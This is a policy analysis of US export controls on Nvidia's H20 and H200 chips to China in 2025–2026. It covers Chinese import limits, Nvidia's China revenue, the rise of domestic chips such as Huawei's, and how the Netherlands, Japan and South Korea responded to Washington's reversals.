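The H200 was harder to refuse because no Chinese chip could match it. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Each could buy up to 100,000 chips, according to ifeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026), so the US limit was about a million in total.

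In July 2026, Chinese officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models but should give priority to Chinese processors for inference, according to a report cited by AsiaOne. Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, less than a fifth of what Washington would allow.

Deliveries began slowly. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in mid-July that very few of the chips had reached China, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). By late August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000.

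In early November AsiaOne, citing two unnamed people, reported that about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. A server with eight H200s had cost about 2 million yuan a year earlier. At that price, 600,000 chips in servers would be worth about $22 billion, but Nvidia's licensed H200 sales up to late October were at most $3.3 billion. Either the stockpile was smaller than reported, or Nvidia had not counted most of it as licensed sales.

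Beijing refused nearly all the H20s but later let in some H200s, which makes sense if officials were considering whether a Chinese chip could replace each one. The H20 was suited to inference, which they wanted to reserve for Chinese processors, while the H200 was useful for training, where those processors were weakest. Fear of an American cut-off does not explain the difference, because Washington had been just as unpredictable about both chips.

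On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed data-centre chips to China. She did not say why or for how long, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing's import limits or the political controversy in Washington over Jensen Huang could explain the halt. A Chinese company that had built its plans around the H200 in July would have lost its authorised supply within about four months.

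### What Nvidia earned in China

The table shows Nvidia's sales to China of the AI chips that Washington restricted and then released. The data-centre totals for 2026 come from Nvidia, and the earlier totals are calculated from the growth rates it reported.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's data-centre revenue worldwide | Sales of these chips to China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | About $39 billion | $4.6 billion of H20s, before the ban |
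| July 2025 | About $41 billion | None |
| October 2025 and January 2026 | About $113 billion together | About $60 million of H20s |
| April 2026 | $75.2 billion | None reported |
| July 2026 | $89.0 billion | Less than $0.9 billion of H200s |
| October 2026 | $107.6 billion | $2.4 billion, mainly H200s |

China spent about half as much on these Nvidia chips in the best quarter after the ban as in the last quarter before it, even though it could now buy a much stronger chip. The earlier figure may be unusually high because Chinese companies were expecting a ban. The chips' share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell from about 12 percent to just over 2 percent.

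Nvidia did not count on Chinese buyers either, and in February, May and August 2026 it left Chinese sales of data-centre processors out of its forecast for the next quarter. The $2.4 billion came in a quarter for which it had forecast no Chinese sales of these processors.

Nvidia's total revenue from Chinese customers held up better. It was $12.3 billion in the year to January 2024, $25.0 billion the next year and $19.7 billion in the year to January 2026, according to edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, which reproduces figures from the company's filings. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 19 percent to 9 percent in that last year, mostly because sales elsewhere grew fast.

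These totals are a poor guide to how many AI chips China received. They include other products, such as gaming cards, and they count a sale as Chinese if the direct customer has its headquarters in China, wherever the goods end up. China's total therefore includes sales to a Chinese manufacturer building servers for an American buyer, or to a Chinese company equipping a data centre abroad. Nvidia previously assigned sales by shipping destination, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region* appears to use the old method, and gives Chinese revenue of $17.1 billion for the year to January 2025. The new method adds about $8 billion, so Chinese customers probably had many of their purchases delivered outside China.

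### Would China have built its own chips anyway?

The Chinese government was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2025. In 2014 it created a national fund to invest in chipmakers, and the next year it made domestic production of key components a goal of its "Made in China 2025" industrial plan. Huawei announced its first Ascend AI chips in 2018, four years before the United States first restricted exports of Nvidia's.

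The 2022 controls gave this effort more support. CSIS writes that the growing use of American restrictions united people and organisations in China that had not been fully committed to reducing their reliance on American technology. Before the controls, a company that could buy the best chips had little reason to help Huawei test its own. In July 2025, an article from CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, argued that the controls had backfired and could give America at best a temporary head start. Its main example is a 2023 Huawei phone with an advanced processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC.

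The CEPA article is about denial, though, and that phone came out almost two years before Washington banned the H20. A permanent ban pushes buyers towards substitutes more strongly than an unpredictable supply does. In the example above, a ban reduces p to zero, so the company has to use Chinese chips. If the supply has a 60 percent chance of lasting, the company keeps buying from Nvidia while it prepares an alternative. The reversals should therefore have led to more substitution than a steady supply would have, but less than a permanent ban.

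Chip-design software is a cleaner test, because Chinese companies could buy most of it both before and after the brief American cut-off of 2025. Beijing's push for Chinese alternatives, which CSIS reported, continued after the restriction ended, which is hard to explain by a lack of access. Beijing most likely kept pushing because the cut-off made it expect another.

The test still has weaknesses. CSIS gives no funding amounts, so the push for Chinese software could have been large or mostly symbolic. Washington had also restricted software for the most advanced chip designs since 2022, and the cut-off came during a trade war that gave Beijing other reasons to distrust American suppliers. New funding for Chinese software also does not mean that customers dropped the American products. Wu argues that restoring access kept Chinese chip designers tied to American suppliers. Both accounts are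 consistent with China continuing to buy American software while preparing to replace it.

The two causes are much harder to separate for AI chips. When the H20 returned, Washington still refused to sell China anything stronger, so Chinese companies would have wanted Huawei to succeed even if they had fully trusted the new offer. Wu concludes that the H20 brought temporary relief without changing China's long-term course, which depends more on domestic mobilisation than on foreign supply. Caixin, a Chinese financial news outlet, described the original H20 restriction as an important bargaining chip in the tariff contest. This suggests that some Chinese readers came to see the chip's availability as a by-product of trade talks, although Bessent had publicly said much the same.

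### How far have Chinese chips replaced Nvidia's?

Chinese companies, including Huawei, Cambricon, Hygon and Alibaba's chip business, supplied more than half of the AI chips sold in China by July 2026, according to Li (2026) in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. Huawei's Eric Xu said in the autumn that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Huawei has an interest in that claim and conceded that data on Nvidia's share are hard to collect, but the claim is consistent with Li's figure. Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that Chinese companies were likely to gain a much larger share of the market for AI servers. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that some analysts expect it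 to reach 90 percent.

Chinese companies' market share can rise without any increase in Chinese production. If Chinese companies and Nvidia each sell a million chips in China, the Chinese share is 50 percent. If the US and Chinese governments then halve Nvidia's sales, the Chinese share rises to 67 percent, although China has fewer new chips than before. Part of Huawei's lead over Nvidia therefore comes from the two governments' decisions to keep Nvidia's chips out.

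The quality of Chinese chips has improved too. Wu puts the Ascend 910C at 60 to 80 percent of the H100's performance at inference. Huawei reaches this level by putting two processors in one package, and it compensates for weaker chips by linking hundreds of them into one system. In September 2026 it was preparing to present the Ascend 960, which would go on sale in 2027. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that the company still trailed Nvidia's top chips but was developing its own memory and exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. The memory would reduce China's exposure to the December 2024 US control, and Bessent had hoped to keep Huawei out of such foreign markets.

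Software has been slower to change. Wu counts more than 4 million developers who use Nvidia's CUDA tools and considers Huawei's alternative much narrower. Rhodium Group expected Huawei to repeat its approach to phones, where it kept its operating system compatible with Android apps until its independent version was ready in 2024. If Huawei can make programs written for CUDA run on Ascend chips, companies can keep using Nvidia's tools while they prepare to switch. Washington might then not see the dependence weakening until it is nearly gone.

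Production is the main uncertainty. Huawei designs its chips but depends largely on SMIC to make them, and the Dutch government does not let SMIC buy the most advanced lithography machines. CEPA's article describes the older machines SMIC used for the phone processor as inefficient. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. Buyers would hardly pay that if Huawei could supply enough chips of similar quality. The price also reflects the H200's advantages in training, so it can't be used to estimate how many Ascend chips SMIC can make, but a surplus of good Chinese chips is very unlikely at that price.

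### Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips

Chinese companies kept trying to buy from Nvidia through every channel still open. Reuters reported in October 2026, according to AsiaOne, that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful Nvidia card that complies with the American limits. The cards' combined list price exceeded $35 billion, more than Nvidia earned from all its Chinese customers in the year to January 2025.

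These orders are somewhat inconsistent with Beijing's campaign the previous year, when it told some of the same companies to cancel orders for a similar card. Officials may have relented as demand for AI grew, or the companies may have ordered hoping to get approval later. If Nvidia delivers the cards, the American argument about dependence will look stronger than it does from the H20 and H200 sales alone.

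Other buyers broke the rules. Blackwell servers, which Nvidia may not sell to China, were on offer there for more than 20 million yuan each. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang conceded that computers with Nvidia's chips had probably been smuggled (Associated Press, *Jensen Huang concedes that computers with Nvidia’s chips have been improperly diverted*, 2026). Smuggling is evidence that some buyers want the chips enough to accept high prices, legal risk and no manufacturer support.

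Chinese developers also rented Nvidia chips abroad. The hearing's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that they were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to develop their models (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Institute for Progress had forecast that rented data centres overseas would supply nearly one third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7 percent, The Straits Times reported. Together, these would make up about two fifths of the total.

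Beijing's limits on H200 imports probably made Chinese companies more vulnerable to an American cut-off in one respect. A chip installed in Shenzhen keeps working if Washington bans further sales, assuming it contains no hidden off switch. But a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia can lose access as soon as the data centre's owner has to comply with a new American rule, such as the remote-access rule of November 2026.

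## Did the reversals cost the United States credibility with allies and companies?

Chinese companies responded to the reversals by buying some American chips while preparing to do without them. Allied governments had to decide whether to keep blocking their own companies' sales to China after Washington had begun to relax some of its limits. Many experts expect the reversals to make allies less willing to keep blocking those sales. They assume that governments judge a country by its past behaviour, an assumption political scientists have disputed since the 1990s.

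### Do governments judge each other by past behaviour?

Schelling, writing during the Cold War, called a reputation for action "one of the few things worth fighting over". Mercer, in *Reputation and international politics*, studied a series of crises before the First World War and concluded the opposite. *Reputation as a Means of Deterrence and Compellence*, published by NIDS, a research institute of Japan's defence ministry, explains that his argument comes from psychology. People tend to attribute behaviour they dislike to the other side's character, and behaviour they welcome to circumstances. The United States can therefore earn a bad reputation with its allies but not a good one, because an ally it defends will think it did so because the ally is valuable, while an ally it abandons will conclude that Americans are weak.

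Press's *What causes credibility?* uses American and British archives to study the Berlin and Cuba crises of 1958 to 1962. The Soviet Union repeatedly made threats and backed down, yet American and British officials found its threats more credible over time. Press argues that they were looking at Soviet power and interests. A later study, *The Credibility of Power* (Press 2004), found that German leaders in the 1930s judged British and French threats by the military balance, not by whether the two countries had kept earlier commitments.

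Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found a different result when they analyzed more than 2,300 military disputes between 1816 and 2001. A country that had backed down without fighting in the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not done so for ten years. The effect was weaker when the challenger had only watched the earlier dispute, and it persisted after a change of leader. Backing down over other issues did not reliably predict a challenge over territory.

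They argue that Press missed the effect of past behaviour because he looked at what officials said during crises. By then, officials have already used a rival's past behaviour to estimate its interests, so they have no reason to mention it again. Dianne Chamberlain replied in War on the Rocks' *Doubling Down on Reputation* (2016) that the two had measured who won earlier disputes, not what others thought of the winner's resolve. A country that is good at winning disputes might face fewer challenges for that reason alone.

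The research closest to export controls is Peterson's *Sending a Message*, which examines American sanctions threats from 1971 to 2000. Targets were less likely to give in if the United States had recently backed down from a threat against another target. The study found weaker evidence that carrying out a threat made the next target more likely to concede.

These findings lead to different predictions about the H20's release.

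| Research | Beijing | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| Mercer | Credits its own pressure and learns little about American character | Blame American character if they dislike the release |
| Press | Looks at each side's current power and interests | Look at what Washington can do to them now, and how much it cares |
| Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo | Asks for more, especially on export controls, even after Trump leaves office | Draw the same lesson, but less strongly |
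| Peterson | Is more likely to resist the next American threat | Are more likely to resist if Washington threatens them too |

Mercer is known as a sceptic about reputation, but his theory predicts that the reversals would damage the US reputation among allies. His critics reply that a long-standing ally may see the United States as being on its own side and excuse the reversals. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler, 2021) describes the field as moving towards agreement that reputation matters under certain conditions, though Yarhi-Milo is hardly neutral in this debate. This research is an imperfect guide to chip controls because most of it concerns war, and a government that lifts a control in exchange for minerals has not simply backed down.

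### How the Netherlands and Japan joined in 2023

In October 2022 Washington restricted its own toolmakers before the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to restrict theirs. According to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, it acted first partly because Chinese factories were buying machines as fast as they could, and partly to show allies that it was willing to bear the costs it was asking them to bear.

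The danger was "backfilling", in which Dutch and Japanese companies would develop and sell the machines that American companies no longer could. CSIS judged that China would probably have needed decades to replace the American machines on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, signalled that her government would make its own assessment rather than copy the American rules, according to The Diplomat (2023). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, led talks with Dutch and Japanese officials in Washington in late January 2023, but a White House spokesman would not say whether they had reached a deal, Fortune (2023) reported. They had reached at least an understanding, since CSIS's sources confirmed that the two countries would restrict advanced lithography machines and prevent backfilling. The governments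 kept the terms secret, probably to make Chinese retaliation less likely. Secrecy also made it harder for Dutch or Japanese politicians to show later that Washington had broken its commitments.

ASMI, a Dutch toolmaker smaller than ASML, estimated that the American rules would affect 40 percent of its sales in China. China provided 16 percent of its revenue, so about 6.4 percent of its total revenue was at risk. In late 2023, shortly before a formal ban began, the Dutch government partly revoked ASML's licence to ship two types of lithography machine, which cost €80 million to €90 million each. DutchNews.nl's *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the government acted under American pressure. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) says that the revocation affected a small number of customers and would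 not materially change the company's 2023 results.

The companies' Chinese business kept growing for a time. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* found that ASML and two large Japanese suppliers, Tokyo Electron and Advantest, all did better in China than in the rest of the world. Chinese factories were probably stockpiling machines before the next round of controls. China's share of ASML's system sales then fell from 41 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025, according to ICT Business' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026*. ASML warned of a significant fall in Chinese sales in 2026 but still expected its total sales to rise from €32.7 billion to at least €34 billion. It probably lost some sales because of the controls, but demand elsewhere more than made up for them.

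### Why restrict what Washington may trade away?

In July 2025, the United States agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official now at the advisory firm Brunswick Group, wrote afterward that allies would wonder why they should accept tougher limits on goods such as chipmaking tools "when the U.S. is prepared to trade them away", Export Compliance Daily reported.

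Other experts agreed. ASPI Strategist's *US alters tech policy, puts chips on the table* (2025) expected allies to face American pressure to cooperate and Chinese pressure not to. Just Security expected European and Asian governments to become more reluctant to cooperate, though it noted that they had begun to suspect commercial motives under Biden. CSIS wrote that American proposals for joint controls now appear "ephemeral". These are informed opinions about what allies will do, and they include no example of a government that refused a control because of the H20.

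Padilla's argument also does not follow directly from Washington's decision to allow sales of a chip to China. Washington kept its limits on advanced chipmaking tools, so American toolmakers were still bearing the cost that their Dutch and Japanese competitors had been asked to share.

An ally could still object that if Nvidia may sell chips to China while ASML may not sell the machines to make them, the Dutch restriction protects Nvidia's market as well as American security. American officials made this objection more plausible when they said they wanted to keep China dependent on American chips, because that plan works only while China cannot make enough of its own.

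### What the Netherlands did

In June 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed a declaration joining Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to coordinate supply chains for chips and AI. That same week the Dutch were lobbying Washington against the MATCH Act, the bill to limit the sale and servicing of foreign chipmaking machines in China, according to *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026). *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (NL Times, 2026) reported that the trip was the second by Dutch ministers over the bill in a short time.

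The proposed MATCH Act would make allies tighten their export controls or face American restrictions on their companies. It is expected to cover ASML's immersion machines, which are less advanced than the extreme ultraviolet machines that the Dutch stopped licensing for China in 2019. By 18 November the Dutch government had formally rejected the bill, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, repeated the objection a week later during talks in Beijing, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Foreign Minister in Beijing* (2026).

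On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China* (2026). Parliament supported the government, The Hague Insider reported in *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (2026). If the bill passes, the government would ask Washington not to enforce the law and would consider countermeasures with the European Union, according to a Reuters report cited in Ma's *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times.

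This is observed behaviour, but the Dutch were resisting a stricter American demand, and the reasons they gave did not include the H20. A small calculation shows why their refusal reveals little about trust. Let b be what a joint control is worth to an ally if Washington keeps its side, p the chance that it does, L the ally's lost sales, and F the penalty Washington would impose for refusing. The ally joins if

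p × b + F > L.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 8 and L is 6. Without a penalty, the ally joins only if p is above 75 percent. With a penalty of 4, it joins if p is above 25 percent, so it could lose much of its trust in Washington and still comply. If Washington then asks for a stricter control that raises L to 10 and leaves b at 8, an ally that faces no penalty refuses even if it trusts Washington completely. The MATCH Act raises both L and F, so the Dutch had reason to oppose it whether or not the H20's release had lowered p.

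### South Korea's shrinking permissions

South Korean companies faced a reversal in the other direction. In 2023 the Commerce Department expanded SK Hynix's status as a "validated end user", which let the company bring American equipment into its Chinese factories without separate licences. By late July 2025, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had threatened to revoke such waivers for Samsung, SK Hynix and Taiwan's TSMC, according to ASPI Strategist.

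The department revoked SK Hynix's status at the end of 2025 and replaced it with annual licences (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*). The licences limit quantities and exclude equipment for upgrading or expanding the factories. The change has a security rationale, since the factories are in China. But an allied company lost its open-ended permission within weeks of Trump's decision to let Chinese companies buy the H200, a stronger chip than they could buy before.

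SK Hynix then asked to equip its factory in Dalian, in north-east China, arguing that higher production there would help pay for new factories in New York. American officials held up the approval, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). The company said the machines would go into an existing empty cleanroom, but the officials saw a possible expansion or upgrade. Reuters reported on 4 December that SK Hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, had given up its option to lease the New York site (Ma, 2026, *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan*). A spokesperson for New York's governor blamed the federal government.

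The stalled licences may not be the only reason, because SK Hynix had also suspended a review of listing Solidigm on the stock market, citing market conditions. Still, SK Hynix linked an export licence to investment in the United States, much as Nvidia had reportedly done over the H20 in April 2025. Washington rejected the argument this time, as it should if the control is firm, but the H20 and H200 deals give companies good reason to try it.

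### Japan and China's January 2026 controls

Japan's main difficulty was with Beijing. In January 2026, just over two months after the Busan truce, China imposed export controls aimed at Japan. CSIS reports that in the first two months Chinese exports of the controlled products to Japan fell 43 percent and rare earth shipments fell 78 percent. Washington had recently persuaded Beijing to suspend several of its restrictions, but this did not protect Japan, an ally that limits its own sales of chipmaking tools to China. The shortage could also affect American companies, because Japan processes Chinese rare earths and other metals for American weapons, cars and chips.

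CSIS argues that undisciplined American use of export controls essentially gives China licence to do the same. The fall in exports was observed, but this explanation for it is opinion, and Beijing had already restricted rare earth sales to Japan during a dispute in 2010. The export figures measure Chinese pressure, not Japanese trust in Washington. If that pressure affects Japan's willingness to join future controls, it probably does so by raising the expected cost, which is equivalent to a larger L.

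### What American exporters report

The most detailed evidence about companies comes from CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey conducted from January to March 2026. Three industry associations sent it to their members, and 31 people gave substantive answers. Most worked for large companies, about two thirds of them in semiconductors. CSIS asked about their licence applications, the effects on business, foreign competitors, ways of coping with delays, and dealings with BIS.

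| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Average licence review | Over 180 days for 56%, over 300 days for 33% |
| Lost business or contracts because of delays | 54% |
| Damaged relationships with existing customers | 62% |
| Lost customers to foreign competitors | 58% |
| More than $10 million of exports delayed | 76% of those that gave a value |
| Restructuring to avoid certain controlled items | 20% |

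CSIS's other report puts the share of companies with more than $10 million in delayed exports at 42 percent. Both figures are consistent if 13 companies reported such delays, since 13 is 76 percent of 17 and 42 percent of 31.

Delays seem to have grown a lot since the 2023 fiscal year, when BIS reported an average review time of 38 days. But the survey may overstate them, because companies with bad experiences were more likely to respond and the associations' members want faster licensing. The survey had no questions about the reversals, so it cannot show that customers left because Washington had traded controls away.

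BIS has had fewer people to process applications. Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff* reports an average turnaround of 76 days, far below the survey's figures but twice the 2023 average. In Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a White House spokesman described the slower reviews as a choice, defending a "nimble and hands-on approach" and saying the days of rubber-stamping were over.

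Bargaining with China may explain part of the delay. Several respondents told CSIS that BIS leaders appeared to be holding applications for China at the last stage while they decided on policy. The median review took 210 days for companies whose main markets included China and 135 days for the others. This comparison covers only 27 companies, however, and exports to China may need closer scrutiny. Such a hold would fit the pause in new controls after Busan, when officials were avoiding decisions that might upset either Beijing or Congress.

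The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated American Export Licensing Regime Eroding Competitiveness With China* reports similar complaints from a July 2026 survey, which also had 31 respondents. Two thirds had waited at least three months for a licence, and 31 percent had applications pending for one to two years. The council, which represents companies that do business in China, also cites other survey results in which about 40 percent of companies reported harm from export controls. Many of these companies described a growing view in China that American suppliers are unreliable.

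### Are foreign buyers avoiding American parts?

Some Chinese buyers were moving away from American suppliers years before the H20 ban. The memory maker YMTC began removing American equipment and parts from its supply chain in 2019, according to *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full time, although no significant American control applied to the company yet. YMTC was reacting to what Washington had done to ZTE and might do next. By 2024, Chinese customers were requiring American and foreign toolmakers to ship from outside the United States and keep American citizens out of their supply chains. A Japanese executive said his company would build two supply chains, one for each bloc.

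These examples show that a company can react to how others are treated, as Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo would expect. But the companies feared new restrictions, and nothing in their behaviour suggests that Washington's willingness to lift old ones discouraged them.

There is less evidence about buyers outside China. Respondents to the CSIS survey described customers looking for suppliers that need no American licence, and CSIS and Just Security both warn that foreign buyers may fear a sudden cut-off. Nvidia's AI chip sales show no such shift. Its worldwide data-centre revenue more than doubled in the 15 months after the H20's release, and little of that growth came from chips licensed for China. Buyers may worry about American policy but have no comparable supplier. Toolmakers and makers of simpler parts face more competition, so any loss of trust should appear in their sales first.

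### The case for flexibility

The bargaining that Bessent defended as a "mosaic" helped American factories get magnets again. If the United States had refused to bargain over any control, it might have kept a better reputation but left car plants idle.

Allies can also benefit from Washington's ability to make deals with Beijing. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government briefly seized control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company that makes simple chips. Exports of its chips from China stopped, which threatened carmakers. Beijing agreed to let the exports resume after trade talks between Trump and Xi in late October, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML posts bumper profits, eyes bright AI future* (2026).

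Partners may also respond more to American power and legal reach than to American consistency, as Press would predict. Taiwan publicly supported the 2022 rule that extended American controls to chips made there. The Dutch reportedly revoked ASML's licence under American pressure, and SK Hynix had to ask Washington for permission to equip its own factory in China. Even though the Dutch reject the MATCH Act, their plan for responding to it begins with asking Washington not to enforce it. This observed behaviour is better evidence than the predictions that allies would stop cooperating.

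But compliance under pressure gives Washington less than willing cooperation would. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* judged that the 2022 controls needed allied help to succeed in the long term, since the Dutch and Japanese had even stronger chokepoints than the United States. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, writing in War on the Rocks, point to research showing that countries that keep their alliance commitments attract more partners and get better terms. That research concerns alliances, not export controls, but the terms of the chip controls have already become more contentious. The Dutch quietly negotiated an understanding in 2023, but in 2026 they were discussing European countermeasures. Washington's stricter demand explains much of that change. American legal reach also depends on the machines containing American technology, which Chinese customers are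 already paying suppliers to remove.
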